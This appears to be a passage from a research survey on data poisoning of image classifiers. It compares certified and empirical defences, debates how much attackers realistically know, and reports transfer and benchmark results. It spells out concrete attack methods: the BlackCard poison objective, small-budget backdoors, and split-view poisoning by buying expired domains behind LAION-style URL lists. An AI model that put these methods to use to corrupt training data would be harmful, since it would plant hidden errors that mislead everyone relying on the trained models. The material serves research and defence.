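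In each step of the standard method, the trainer shortens ("clips") any image's gradient that exceeds a fixed length, so that no single image can change the weights much, and then adds random noise to the combined gradient. In practice this may protect against more poisoned images than the formula guarantees, because the noise can outweigh a weak signal from the poison.

Geiping and colleagues tested this defence against gradient matching on CIFAR-10. To push the attack's success rate below 15%, they had to add enough noise to lower accuracy on clean images by more than 20 percentage points, from about 92%. To save computation, they clipped the combined gradient of each batch instead of each image's gradient. A single image could then contribute much more to a step than under the standard method, so the experiment is more a test of noisy training than of formal privacy.

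Geiping and colleagues also tried an attacker who knows the noise level. This attacker clips the poison gradient and adds fresh noise to it at every adjustment, so that the poisoned images are optimised to work despite the noise. They describe this as a simple but good counter-attack.

The 20-point loss comes from one 2020 recipe and isn't a limit on private training in general. SAGE has since held the same attack to a lower success rate, with accuracy about 5 points lower than in undefended networks, but it offers no guarantee.

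### Voting among separately trained models

A certificate removes the need to guess what a clever attacker might try, because it covers every attack within its threat model. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtain one by training many models on separate parts of the data:

1. Add up the pixel values of each training image and divide the sum by k, the number of models. The remainder decides which model gets the image.
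2. Train each model only on its own images, in a fixed order and with a fixed seed.
3. To classify a new image, let all k models vote and return the most common label. A tie goes to the class that comes earlier in the list.

An image that an attacker inserts reaches only one model, so it can change only one vote. Suppose that 50 models classify a picture, and 28 vote "dog", 15 "frog" and 7 something else. If the attacker turns six dog votes into frog votes, dog still wins by 22 to 21. A seventh change makes it 21 to 22. The prediction is therefore safe against any six insertions or deletions. In general, the certified number is

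⌊(n₁ − n₂) / 2⌋,

where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, and the brackets mean rounding down. If the runner-up comes earlier in the list of classes, the trainer first subtracts one from the margin.

The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the data, the architecture, the seed and the rule for dividing the images among the models, because the proof assumes that a single poisoned image gives the attacker full control of one model's vote. Real attacks would probably need many more poisoned images than the certified number.

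Altering an image counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the new pixel values may send the image to a different model. The six changes in the example therefore cover only three altered images. The proof holds for perturbations of any size and for any labels.

Levine and Feizi also describe a version of their defence for attackers who can change labels but not pixels. Since the pixels are trustworthy, every model can learn features from all the images without using labels, and only the labels are divided among the models. The table shows how many changes the method can tolerate while still guaranteeing a correct answer on half of the test images.

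| Dataset | What the attacker may do | Models | Clean accuracy | Certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Insert or delete images | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | Insert or delete images | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| GTSRB | Insert or delete images | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
| MNIST | Flip labels | 3,000 | 93.90% | 645 |
| CIFAR-10 | Flip labels | 1,000 | 89.02% | 392 |
| GTSRB | Flip labels | 400 | 95.80% | 176 |

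The numbers for label flips look much better, but they don't apply to gradient matching or any other attack that alters pixels. Against those attacks, the figure for CIFAR-10 is nine changes, or four altered images out of 50,000. The attacker may also use this budget anew for each test image, so the table doesn't describe a single poisoned dataset used against all of them at once.

Adding models doesn't solve the problem. The opening threat model allows 500 altered images, which count as 1,000 changes. Since k models can certify robustness to at most k/2 changes, the trainer would need at least 2,000 models, each with about 25 training images. With 1,000 models trained on 50 images each, accuracy on CIFAR-10 had already fallen to 44.52%.

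*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the certificate can also cover backdoors, but only if the trigger cannot fool the models without poisoned training data. This is because the votes must be counted on the picture with the trigger in it, and a large margin on the clean picture does not guarantee a large margin on the triggered one.

In *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) reduce the worst-case effect of each poisoned image by training the models on overlapping sets built from smaller pieces. This raised the share of test images with a certificate by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on GTSRB, with the same clean accuracy. Another variant, bagging, trains each model on a random sample of the data and gives guarantees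 that hold with a certain probability.

Levine and Feizi describe an earlier certified defence whose threat model is closer to that of gradient matching, since it covers small pixel changes to correctly labelled images. It adds random noise to the training data and takes a vote among the resulting models. On a two-digit version of MNIST, the largest change it could certify was equivalent to two pixels across all 13,007 training images combined.

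### Bounding the reachable weights

Unlike voting, which changes how the model is built, Abstract Gradient Training (AGT) leaves ordinary training as it is and calculates how far an attacker could shift the weights. It is an earlier method from the group that produced the exact certificates of Sosnin and colleagues. AGT keeps a lower and an upper limit for every weight, and after each training step it widens the limits enough to cover any change the allowed poison could have caused.

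The two-number model shows one step of such a calculation. Training starts at (0, 0), and the attacker may change each number in the image (2, 0) by up to 0.5. After one step, the first weight must lie between −1.15 and −0.65, and the second between 0.25 and 0.75. An image (1, 5) has a score of at least −1.15 + 5 × 0.25 = +0.10, which is positive, so no allowed poison can change its label. The target (1, 2) could have any score from −0.65 to +0.85, so the calculation can't certify it. This is the correct result, because the attack described earlier succeeds on that image.

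These limits are exact for one step but become too wide in later steps. The calculation combines the ranges for the weights and the image as if the attacker could choose the two separately, although both depend on the same altered image. Similarly, v − v is always zero, but if v lies between −1 and 1, subtracting its range from itself gives −2 to 2. These errors build up over thousands of steps, so a safe model may not get a guarantee, but any guarantee it does get is still valid.

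AGT assumes a fixed seed, a fixed batch order, and an attacker with full knowledge whose changes stay within a stated limit. It can handle large models, but the bounds it computes may be too loose to be useful. On the small problems that Sosnin and colleagues tried, AGT and related methods certified 0% accuracy. They attribute this to using smaller datasets than earlier work did. With a batch of 20, one altered example accounts for a twentieth of the training step.

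### Solving for the worst attack exactly

Sosnin and colleagues avoid the widening by describing the whole training run as a single optimisation problem. Each training example has a variable that is 1 if the attacker has altered it and 0 otherwise, and at most n of these variables can be 1. Other variables represent the altered values, the weights after each step and the predictions on the test set. Equations relate all these variables exactly as training would. Because some variables must be whole numbers, the problem is a mixed-integer program.

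The solver divides the possibilities into groups and discards any group that can't contain a better attack than the best one found so far. It tracks the damage done by that best attack and an upper limit on the damage any attack can do. If these become equal, the solver has proved that the attack it found is the worst possible. If time runs out first, the limit is still a valid certificate, and by design it is at least as tight as the one AGT would give.

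Sosnin and colleagues also run a search to find strong attacks quickly. It swaps a few poisoned examples for clean ones, retrains the model for each candidate and passes any improvement to the solver.

The experiments are tiny compared with image classification. Every model has a single linear layer, and the datasets contain no images:

- **Iris:** 80 training examples, each with four measurements of a flower.
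- **Diabetes:** 320 patients, for whom the model predicts the progression of the disease.
- **Halfmoons:** 100 artificial points in two interlocking crescents.

One Iris experiment trains for 16 steps, compared with about 15,600 for the CIFAR-10 runs described earlier. On Diabetes, the attacker may shift the recorded outcomes of 50 patients by a limited amount, and the worst attack makes the training loss oscillate instead of settling. On Halfmoons, the solver proved within its one-hour limit that it had found the worst attack only when fewer than six labels were flipped.

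The number of possibilities helps explain that limit. There are 3.9 million ways to choose four labels out of 100, 75 million to choose five, and 1.2 billion to choose six. The solver doesn't have to try them all, but its bounds get looser as the budget grows, so it can rule out fewer of them at a time.

A faster exact method may not exist. Gupta and colleagues prove that even for linear classifiers, finding the fewest label changes that would allow a chosen wrong prediction is NP-complete. No known algorithm for NP-complete problems stays fast as the problem grows, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

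Gupta and colleagues therefore settle for a lower and an upper limit. To get the lower limit, they split the dataset into small parts, find the exact answer for each part and add up the results. The sum can't exceed the answer for the whole dataset, because any set of changes that works on the whole dataset must also work on every part of it. This limit is guaranteed for any training algorithm the victim uses, but only if the finished classifier fits all the training labels, and many classifiers don't.

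## Why study so knowledgeable an attacker

Most people who could slip pictures into a training set know far less about the trainer's system than a white-box attacker does. Researchers still test defences against white-box attackers, usually because of a worst-case argument with two premises:

1. A defence that holds against an attacker with full knowledge also holds against an attacker who knows less and can change the same things.
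2. A trainer cannot count on keeping the data and the design secret.

If both are true, defences should have to pass a white-box test, because a defence that passes also protects against every attacker who knows less. Relying on an easier test leaves the trainer exposed as soon as an attacker learns more.

The premise about secrecy comes from cryptography, where Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtains everything but the key. This is now called Kerckhoffs's principle. A short key is easier to change than a design, which many people know and which takes a long time to replace. Experience with image classifiers is also a reason not to rely on an attacker's ignorance. Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification*, a survey written for defenders, report that many proposed defences have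 proved ineffective against attackers who adapt to them.

### Proofs and experiments

In a proof, it is sound to assume a knowledgeable attacker, because an attacker can always ignore part of what they know. A certificate that covers an informed attacker therefore also covers a less informed one.

An experiment is different because it tries only the attacks that the tester managed to compute, so it can miss one that works. In the two-number model, suppose the trainer rounds every value in the training images to the nearest multiple of 0.2, which leaves both clean images unchanged. A very small change to a training image disappears in the rounding, so the gradient of the target's score with respect to the training pixels is zero. A white-box attacker who knows about the rounding and follows only that gradient never changes the image. An attacker who doesn't know about the rounding computes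 a change for training without rounding and submits (2, 0.6). The rounding leaves this image unchanged, the weights become (−0.9, 0.2), and the target scores −0.5, so the attack succeeds.

The informed attacker could have submitted the same image, so the knowledge itself did no harm, but the tester used it poorly. Testers have made the same mistake with real defences against adversarial examples. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and got around seven of them with techniques designed for models whose gradients mislead an attacker.

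Poisoning tests are even more likely to miss the worst case, because nobody can search all the datasets an attacker might build for a deep network. For example, a trainer who tested ResNet-18 only against the Poison Frogs objective would think it almost immune, although gradient matching usually succeeds with the same knowledge, budget and perturbation bound.

White-box experiments are therefore more useful for refuting a defence than for confirming one. One successful attack shows that the defence fails within the stated threat model, but an attack may fail only because the tester needs a better method. As with gradient masking, testers can discover that a white-box attack was too weak by also running transferred and deliberately simple attacks.

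### What a trainer can keep secret

Some parts of a training setup are much harder to keep secret than others. Many classifiers use a published architecture, and their training often starts from published weights. Datasets collected from the web often come with a public list of image addresses, so an attacker can download nearly all the same images. A company's private photographs are harder to obtain, though employees, contractors and annotators may have access to them.

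The random seed is easy to keep secret because the trainer can draw it after all the data has arrived and use a new one for each run. In this way it resembles a cryptographic key, which Kerckhoffs's principle allows a defender to hide. A defence that depends on fresh random draws, as differential privacy does, is therefore compatible with the principle. A white-box test that includes the seed gives the attacker more knowledge than the principle requires.

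The seed is a weak key, though. An attacker who lacks a good key has almost no chance of reading an encrypted message, but gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time against ResNet-18 networks whose seeds the attacker did not know. Hiding the seed has more effect on which attacks succeed than on whether poisoning works at all.

### The realism objection

Critics object that the attackers assumed in white-box tests hardly exist. Suciu and colleagues argue that overestimating the attacker in an evaluation gives an inaccurate picture of the threat to real applications. They also point out that most security-critical systems use proprietary models, so an outsider is unlikely to have the access that many attacks assume.

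Apruzzese and colleagues made a similar case in "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients". According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they worked with both industry and academia and could not identify any attacker who computes gradients to build real attacks. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the objection for network intrusion detection systems. It argues that outsiders cannot access such a model's gradients and usually cannot query it, and that the most practical attacks are blind changes that require no knowledge. It adds that most defences against gradient-based attacks take a lot of resources and bring little benefit in this field.

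Neither paper is about images, but similar doubts exist about vision. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) notes that most researchers call a network robust if it correctly classifies a certain share of altered test images, and that it remains unclear how this definition applies to deployed vision systems.

The strongest form of the objection is that a defence can lower a model's accuracy for every user, including in places where no capable attacker is interested in the model. The noisy training that Geiping and colleagues tried, for example, lowered accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. A trainer with limited time might prevent more harm by checking labels and restricting who can edit the dataset, because an attacker who can plant a backdoor with a few mislabelled pictures and a white square has no reason to use a harder method.

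Surveys of practitioners give the objection only limited support. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey of 28 organisations that were significantly more afraid of poisoning than of other attacks on machine learning. This suggests that companies see poisoning as a practical threat, but it is not evidence that attacks are common or of how much a likely attacker knows.

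Gradients help an attacker more when each candidate attack takes longer to test. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) assumes that an attacker without gradients would follow much the same strategy as one with them, but pick candidate changes at random and keep the best. On this view, the gradient only makes the search more efficient. Random search is practical against a finished model that returns an answer in milliseconds, but much less so for poisoning, where testing one candidate dataset takes a whole training run. With the compute of about four training runs, the method of Engstrom and colleagues calculates the effect of every poisoned pixel at once, while a random search would test only about four candidate datasets.

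A poisoning attacker's main tool is gradients computed on a surrogate model, so a company does not take that tool away by hiding its own model's weights. The lack of known cases is also weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because a targeted attack shows up only as one wrong label, which most companies would put down to ordinary error. This does not show that such attacks take place, only that they could go unnoticed.

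How much the objection matters in practice depends on how much less effective an attack becomes when the attacker knows less. If poisoning failed under those conditions, white-box results would be little evidence of real danger. Several groups have measured the loss in effectiveness, with quite different results.

### Unknown crops and unknown architectures

Geiping and colleagues tested an attack that does not account for the victim's random crops and flips, using a poison budget of 1% and a perturbation bound of 16.

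| Victim crops and flips images | Attacker allows for it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 100% |
| Yes | No | 32.5% |
| Yes | Yes | 91.25% |

In the middle row, augmentation stops two attacks in three, largely because the attacker has not accounted for it. The last row shows the full method described earlier, which includes crops and flips in the calculation and restores most of the lost success. The attacker needs only a rough idea of what kinds of crop the victim uses, which is easy to guess because nearly everyone uses similar ones. A trainer who saw only the first two rows would therefore overestimate how much protection augmentation gives.

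An unfamiliar architecture is a bigger obstacle. The next table gives success rates on a CIFAR-10 benchmark with a bound of 8. The attacker computes the poison on one set of networks, and the victim trains one of three architectures from scratch.

| Networks used to compute the poison | ResNet-18 victim | MobileNet-V2 victim | VGG11 victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Four ResNet-18s | 55% | 37% | 7% |
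| Two of each architecture | 49% | 38% | 35% |

Poison made on ResNet-18 worked nearly as well against MobileNet-V2, which Geiping and colleagues describe as a similar architecture, but rarely against VGG11. Adding three more ResNet-18s did not help against VGG11, whereas using six models of mixed architectures raised the success rate from 8% to 35%. The attacker therefore gains more from varying the architectures than from adding models of the same one. Someone who doesn't know the victim's architecture but can list the likely ones can include them all, though this takes more computation. These tests don't show how well the mixed set would work against a fourth architecture that it left out.

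Geiping and colleagues also tried Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a model on a customer's dataset without revealing how. They used it to train five times on a version of ImageNet with 0.1% of the images poisoned. The attacker's label was among the model's top five guesses for the target in every run, but it was the top guess, the usual standard for success, in only one. The bound was 32, four times the bound in the benchmark above. The result shows that poisoning can work against a commercial system whose internals the attacker cannot see, but five runs on one target are far too few to give a reliable success rate.

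### The FAIL experiments

Suciu and colleagues used the dimensions of their FAIL framework to take away an attacker's knowledge one part at a time. They compared evasion with StingRay, a poisoning attack of their own design. For images, StingRay works as follows:

1. Choose training images that already have the desired label and whose features in a middle layer of the network are close to the target's.
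2. Change some of their pixels to bring these features closer still.
3. Add the results to the batches with which the victim updates an already trained network.
4. Stop when the attack works on the attacker's own copy, or after 64 poisoned images.

In the full version of the attack, the attacker also discards any poisoned example that would noticeably harm the model's other predictions. Suciu and colleagues left out this step when they varied the attacker's knowledge.

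The attacker builds a surrogate using only what the experiment lets it know about the victim. Suciu and colleagues hid features of an image by cropping a frame of pixels from the attacker's copies, and hid the architecture by giving the attacker a network with fewer layers or neurons. The table compares evasion on handwritten digits, StingRay on CIFAR-10, and StingRay on a linear classifier that detects malicious Android apps. Each figure is the share of all attempts that would work on the victim's model. Paired figures come from two versions of the test.

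| What the attacker lacks | Evasion, digits | Poisoning, CIFAR-10 | Poisoning, Android apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 74% | 50% |
| Some of the features | 3%, 7% | 67%, 74% | 5%, 13% |
| Details of the model or its training | 10%, 20% | 68%, 72% | 42%, 48% |
| Some of the training data | 18% | 76% | 27% |

Missing knowledge ruined the evasion attack but made little difference to poisoning on CIFAR-10. The difference was also small when attackers launched only the poisoning attacks that had worked in trial runs. The white-box attacker succeeded on 70% of targets, and the less informed ones on 62% to 71%.

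The evasion and poisoning results are hard to compare directly because the two attacks used different datasets, networks and methods. The poisoner also had the unusual advantages of attacking an already trained victim and controlling the make-up of its update batches. The shallower and narrower surrogates resembled the victim's network much more closely than ResNet-18 resembles VGG11, which may be why using the wrong architecture reduced the attack's success much less here than in the tests by Geiping and colleagues.

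Hiding features from attackers worked well for Android apps. The attackers with missing features succeeded in 77% and 79% of their rehearsals but rarely on the real detector, so they would have overestimated their chances. This is evidence that secrecy can help, although there is much less to hide in an image classifier than in a malware detector, because the classifier's inputs are pixel values.

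StingRay sometimes succeeded more often when the attacker was more restricted. In the rehearsed version, an attacker who could change only 75% of each image's pixels succeeded on 78% of targets, compared with 70% for one who could change them all. This could not happen if StingRay found the best possible attack, because the freer attacker could always leave a quarter of the pixels alone. Part of the difference may be chance, since each test had 100 targets. Suciu and colleagues suggest that the restriction kept the total change smaller and the poison less conspicuous. They conclude more generally that success may not rise steadily with knowledge, so again the white-box figure is not a reliable upper limit.

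The rehearsals also show how many attacks fail because of randomness the attacker doesn't know. In the white-box test, 78 of 100 attacks worked on the attacker's copy, and 70 of these worked again on the victim's network. Suciu and colleagues traced the difference to the software, which did not process the images in the same order every time.

### A standard benchmark

Schwarzschild and colleagues suspected that published success rates depended on convenient test conditions. They repeated earlier experiments with randomly chosen images, running 100 trials of each, and then changed one condition at a time. In their original settings, feature collision succeeded 92% of the time and the convex polytope attack 88%. Switching the victim's optimiser to stochastic gradient descent and adding random crops and flips lowered these rates to 51% and 19%. Changing the victim's architecture brought both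 below 20%.

Knowing the exact target image also mattered. When Schwarzschild and colleagues flipped the target image horizontally, feature collision succeeded only 7% of the time. This is a serious weakness for attackers who want a camera to misclassify a real object, at least for those who do not plan for such changes, because they cannot know the final picture in advance.

They then built a benchmark that tests every attack under the same conditions. In one test, the victim takes a network trained on CIFAR-100, freezes it and trains a new last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, of which 25 are poisoned with a bound of 8. A similar test uses TinyImageNet. The white-box attacker has the network that the victim freezes, while the black-box attacker has one with a different architecture.

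| Attack | CIFAR-10, white-box | CIFAR-10, black-box | TinyImageNet, white-box | TinyImageNet, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 49% | 2% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 14% | 1% |
| Bullseye | 85% | 8.5% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Label-consistent backdoor | 5% | 6.5% | 3% | 1% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10% | 9.5% | 3% | 0.5% |

The bullseye attack's success rate fell by about nine-tenths when the attacker lacked access to the victim's network. On CIFAR-10, white-box success rates ranged from 5% to 85%, but black-box rates were all between 6.5% and 9.5%, which is too close to rank the attacks. Some of the black-box successes may not be due to poison, because a last layer trained on 2,500 images makes many mistakes, and a few will happen to match the attacker's label.

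This is the best evidence for the realism objection, since someone who read only the white-box columns would greatly overestimate what an outsider can do. But the test withholds the architecture and the weights together, so it does not show how well an attacker would do with the right architecture but different weights, which is a common position for an outsider. The test also uses a single surrogate, although a mixed set of surrogates made a large difference for gradient matching.

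In the part of the benchmark where victims train from scratch, the attacker cannot know the victim's weights in advance. On CIFAR-10, gradient matching had an average success rate of 26% across three architectures, and no other attack exceeded 3%. On TinyImageNet, where the attacker knew the victim's architecture, the bullseye attack succeeded in 44% of trials and gradient matching in 32%. With only 25 trials per attack, that is a difference of three successful attacks.

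### Attacks designed for ignorance

The results so far mostly come from attacks that someone designed with good knowledge and then tested without it. Guo and Liu (2020), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, started from ignorance instead. The attacker in their method, BlackCard, knows only what task the victim's model performs and which labels it uses. The attacker first takes a public network P for a similar task and trains it further with the target t mislabelled as the class of some base image b. This produces a second network, A, which already makes the desired error. The attacker then computes a poisoned image

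x = the x that minimises ‖x − b‖² + α(‖f(x) − 1‖² − ‖φ(x) − φ(b)‖² + ‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖²),

where f(x) is the probability that A gives to the attacker's label, φ(x) is the list of features that P computes, and α sets the balance. The first term makes x look like b to a person. The next one makes A confident in the attacker's label. The last two push the features of x away from b and towards t, so that A can only be reacting to what x shares with the target.

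Guo and Liu report that a single poisoned image succeeded at least 98% of the time on five of six tasks. On the sixth, CIFAR-10, one image succeeded 10.4% of the time and several images succeeded 100% of the time. These figures are higher than any black-box attacker achieved on the benchmark, but the tasks are very different. The main target was a plain black card, which belongs to none of the classes. Training on clean photographs does little to determine how a network labels a black card, whereas training on thousands of pictures of dogs teaches it to label dogs correctly. Guo and Liu also set no fixed limit on the change to each pixel. They show a few other targets, including a red card and a traffic sign, but only as examples.

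BlackCard works when its public surrogate network is about as accurate as the victim's network or less accurate, but it can fail when the surrogate is clearly better. With a CIFAR-10 surrogate that was 92% accurate and a victim that was 74% accurate, the victim's confidence in the attacker's label was 0.15%. With the roles reversed, it was 98%. Guo and Liu explain that a weak victim may be unable to learn the target's features from the poison. An attacker can choose a mediocre surrogate to avoid this, so an attacker with "no knowledge" is in practice guessing that the victim's model is reasonably good.

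Backdoors need the least knowledge, as the white squares in earlier experiments suggest. Feng and colleagues claim that Eminence succeeds at least 90% of the time with a poison budget of 0.01% or less (at most five images on CIFAR-10) and transfers well to unfamiliar models. Their comparison with older attacks needs some caution, because they list *BadNets* as needing a 7% budget to pass 90% success, while Wang and colleagues found that it passed 96% on four datasets with 0.5%. Differences in test conditions can evidently change the required budget more than tenfold.

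### Getting images into someone else's training set

All these attacks assume that the attacker can get poisoned images into the victim's data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out that hundreds of papers take this ability for granted, and investigate whether an unskilled outsider with little money could have it.

Very large image datasets are often just lists of web addresses, each with a caption. The publisher does not distribute the pictures, so everyone who wants the dataset downloads them afresh. Carlini and colleagues call their attack on such lists split-view poisoning, because the trainer may receive different pictures from those the publisher saw:

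1. The attacker downloads the public list.
2. They find images hosted on domain names whose owners have let them expire.
3. They buy the domains that offer the most images for the money, or those whose captions suit the attack.
4. They serve poisoned images to everyone who downloads the dataset from then on.

For less than $60 a year, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of each dataset. For LAION-400M, which contains about 408 million images, that is about 40,000 images. With $1,000, the attacker could control at least 0.05% of LAION-400M, or about 200,000 images. Carlini and colleagues give slightly inconsistent ranges for what $1,000 buys across all the datasets. The range is 0.02% to 0.79% in their text and at least 0.01% to 0.61% in their table, which includes three newer datasets. Even a new list can be vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and by the day of its release,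 domains costing less than $1,000 in total hosted 0.1% of its images.

Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each dataset and recorded the requests to see whether anyone still downloads these lists. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They served no images, so nobody's data was affected.

They then simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. The attacker could replace pictures but not captions, so they replaced pictures whose captions already named the class they wanted. After they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, the trained model gave one chosen image the wrong label in 60% of attempts. In a second test that also replaced 1,000 images, a filter for sexual content wrongly flagged a chosen image more than 90% of the time. The model in the first test learns to match pictures with captions and classifies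 an image by comparing it with the name of each class, so it differs slightly from the fixed-label classifiers in the CIFAR-10 experiments.

These costs weaken the claim that poisoning is unrealistic, but they don't show that real poisoners need white-box methods. The owner of a domain can replace a picture entirely, with no perturbation bound, and could even serve the target image itself under a caption that names the wrong class, which the opening threat model rules out. The worst-case argument compares only attackers with the same capability, so it doesn't apply to this attacker, who knows less than a white-box poisoner but can change more. A guarantee against changes of 16 levels per pixel would not protect a trainer from someone with $60 and an expired domain. Computing subtle poison becomes worthwhile when somebody checks the pictures, or when a filter compares them with their captions.

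A second attack in the paper targets datasets built from periodic snapshots, such as copies of Wikipedia. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but the schedule lets an attacker predict when the snapshot will capture a given article. An edit made just before that moment stays in the snapshot even if an editor soon removes it from the article. Randomising the order of the articles, or holding back recent edits until trusted moderators have reviewed them, would make the attack harder.

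A dataset's publisher can defend against split-view poisoning by storing a cryptographic hash of every image, a short code that changes if the file changes at all. The trainer then rejects any image whose hash does not match. After a warning from Carlini and colleagues, six of the ten datasets in the original study adopted this defense. Carlini and colleagues also added support for it to the most popular download tool. However, the check also rejects images with harmless changes, such as photographs a website has resized. They found that 175 million images in LAION-400M had changed noticeably within months of its release. A strict check would have discarded all of them, more than 40% of the dataset.

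Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset when they wrote. They searched data up to August 2022 for signs of one, looking for domains that had changed both their owner and their pictures. In CC3M, a set of 3.3 million captioned images, they compared picture content and found one such domain, whose new owner was serving advertisements. They found no malicious domain in LAION-400M, but they examined only a few thousand of the roughly four million domains with altered images. The search could not have caught someone who uploads poisoned pictures to an ordinary photo-sharing site, because the site's owner stays the same.
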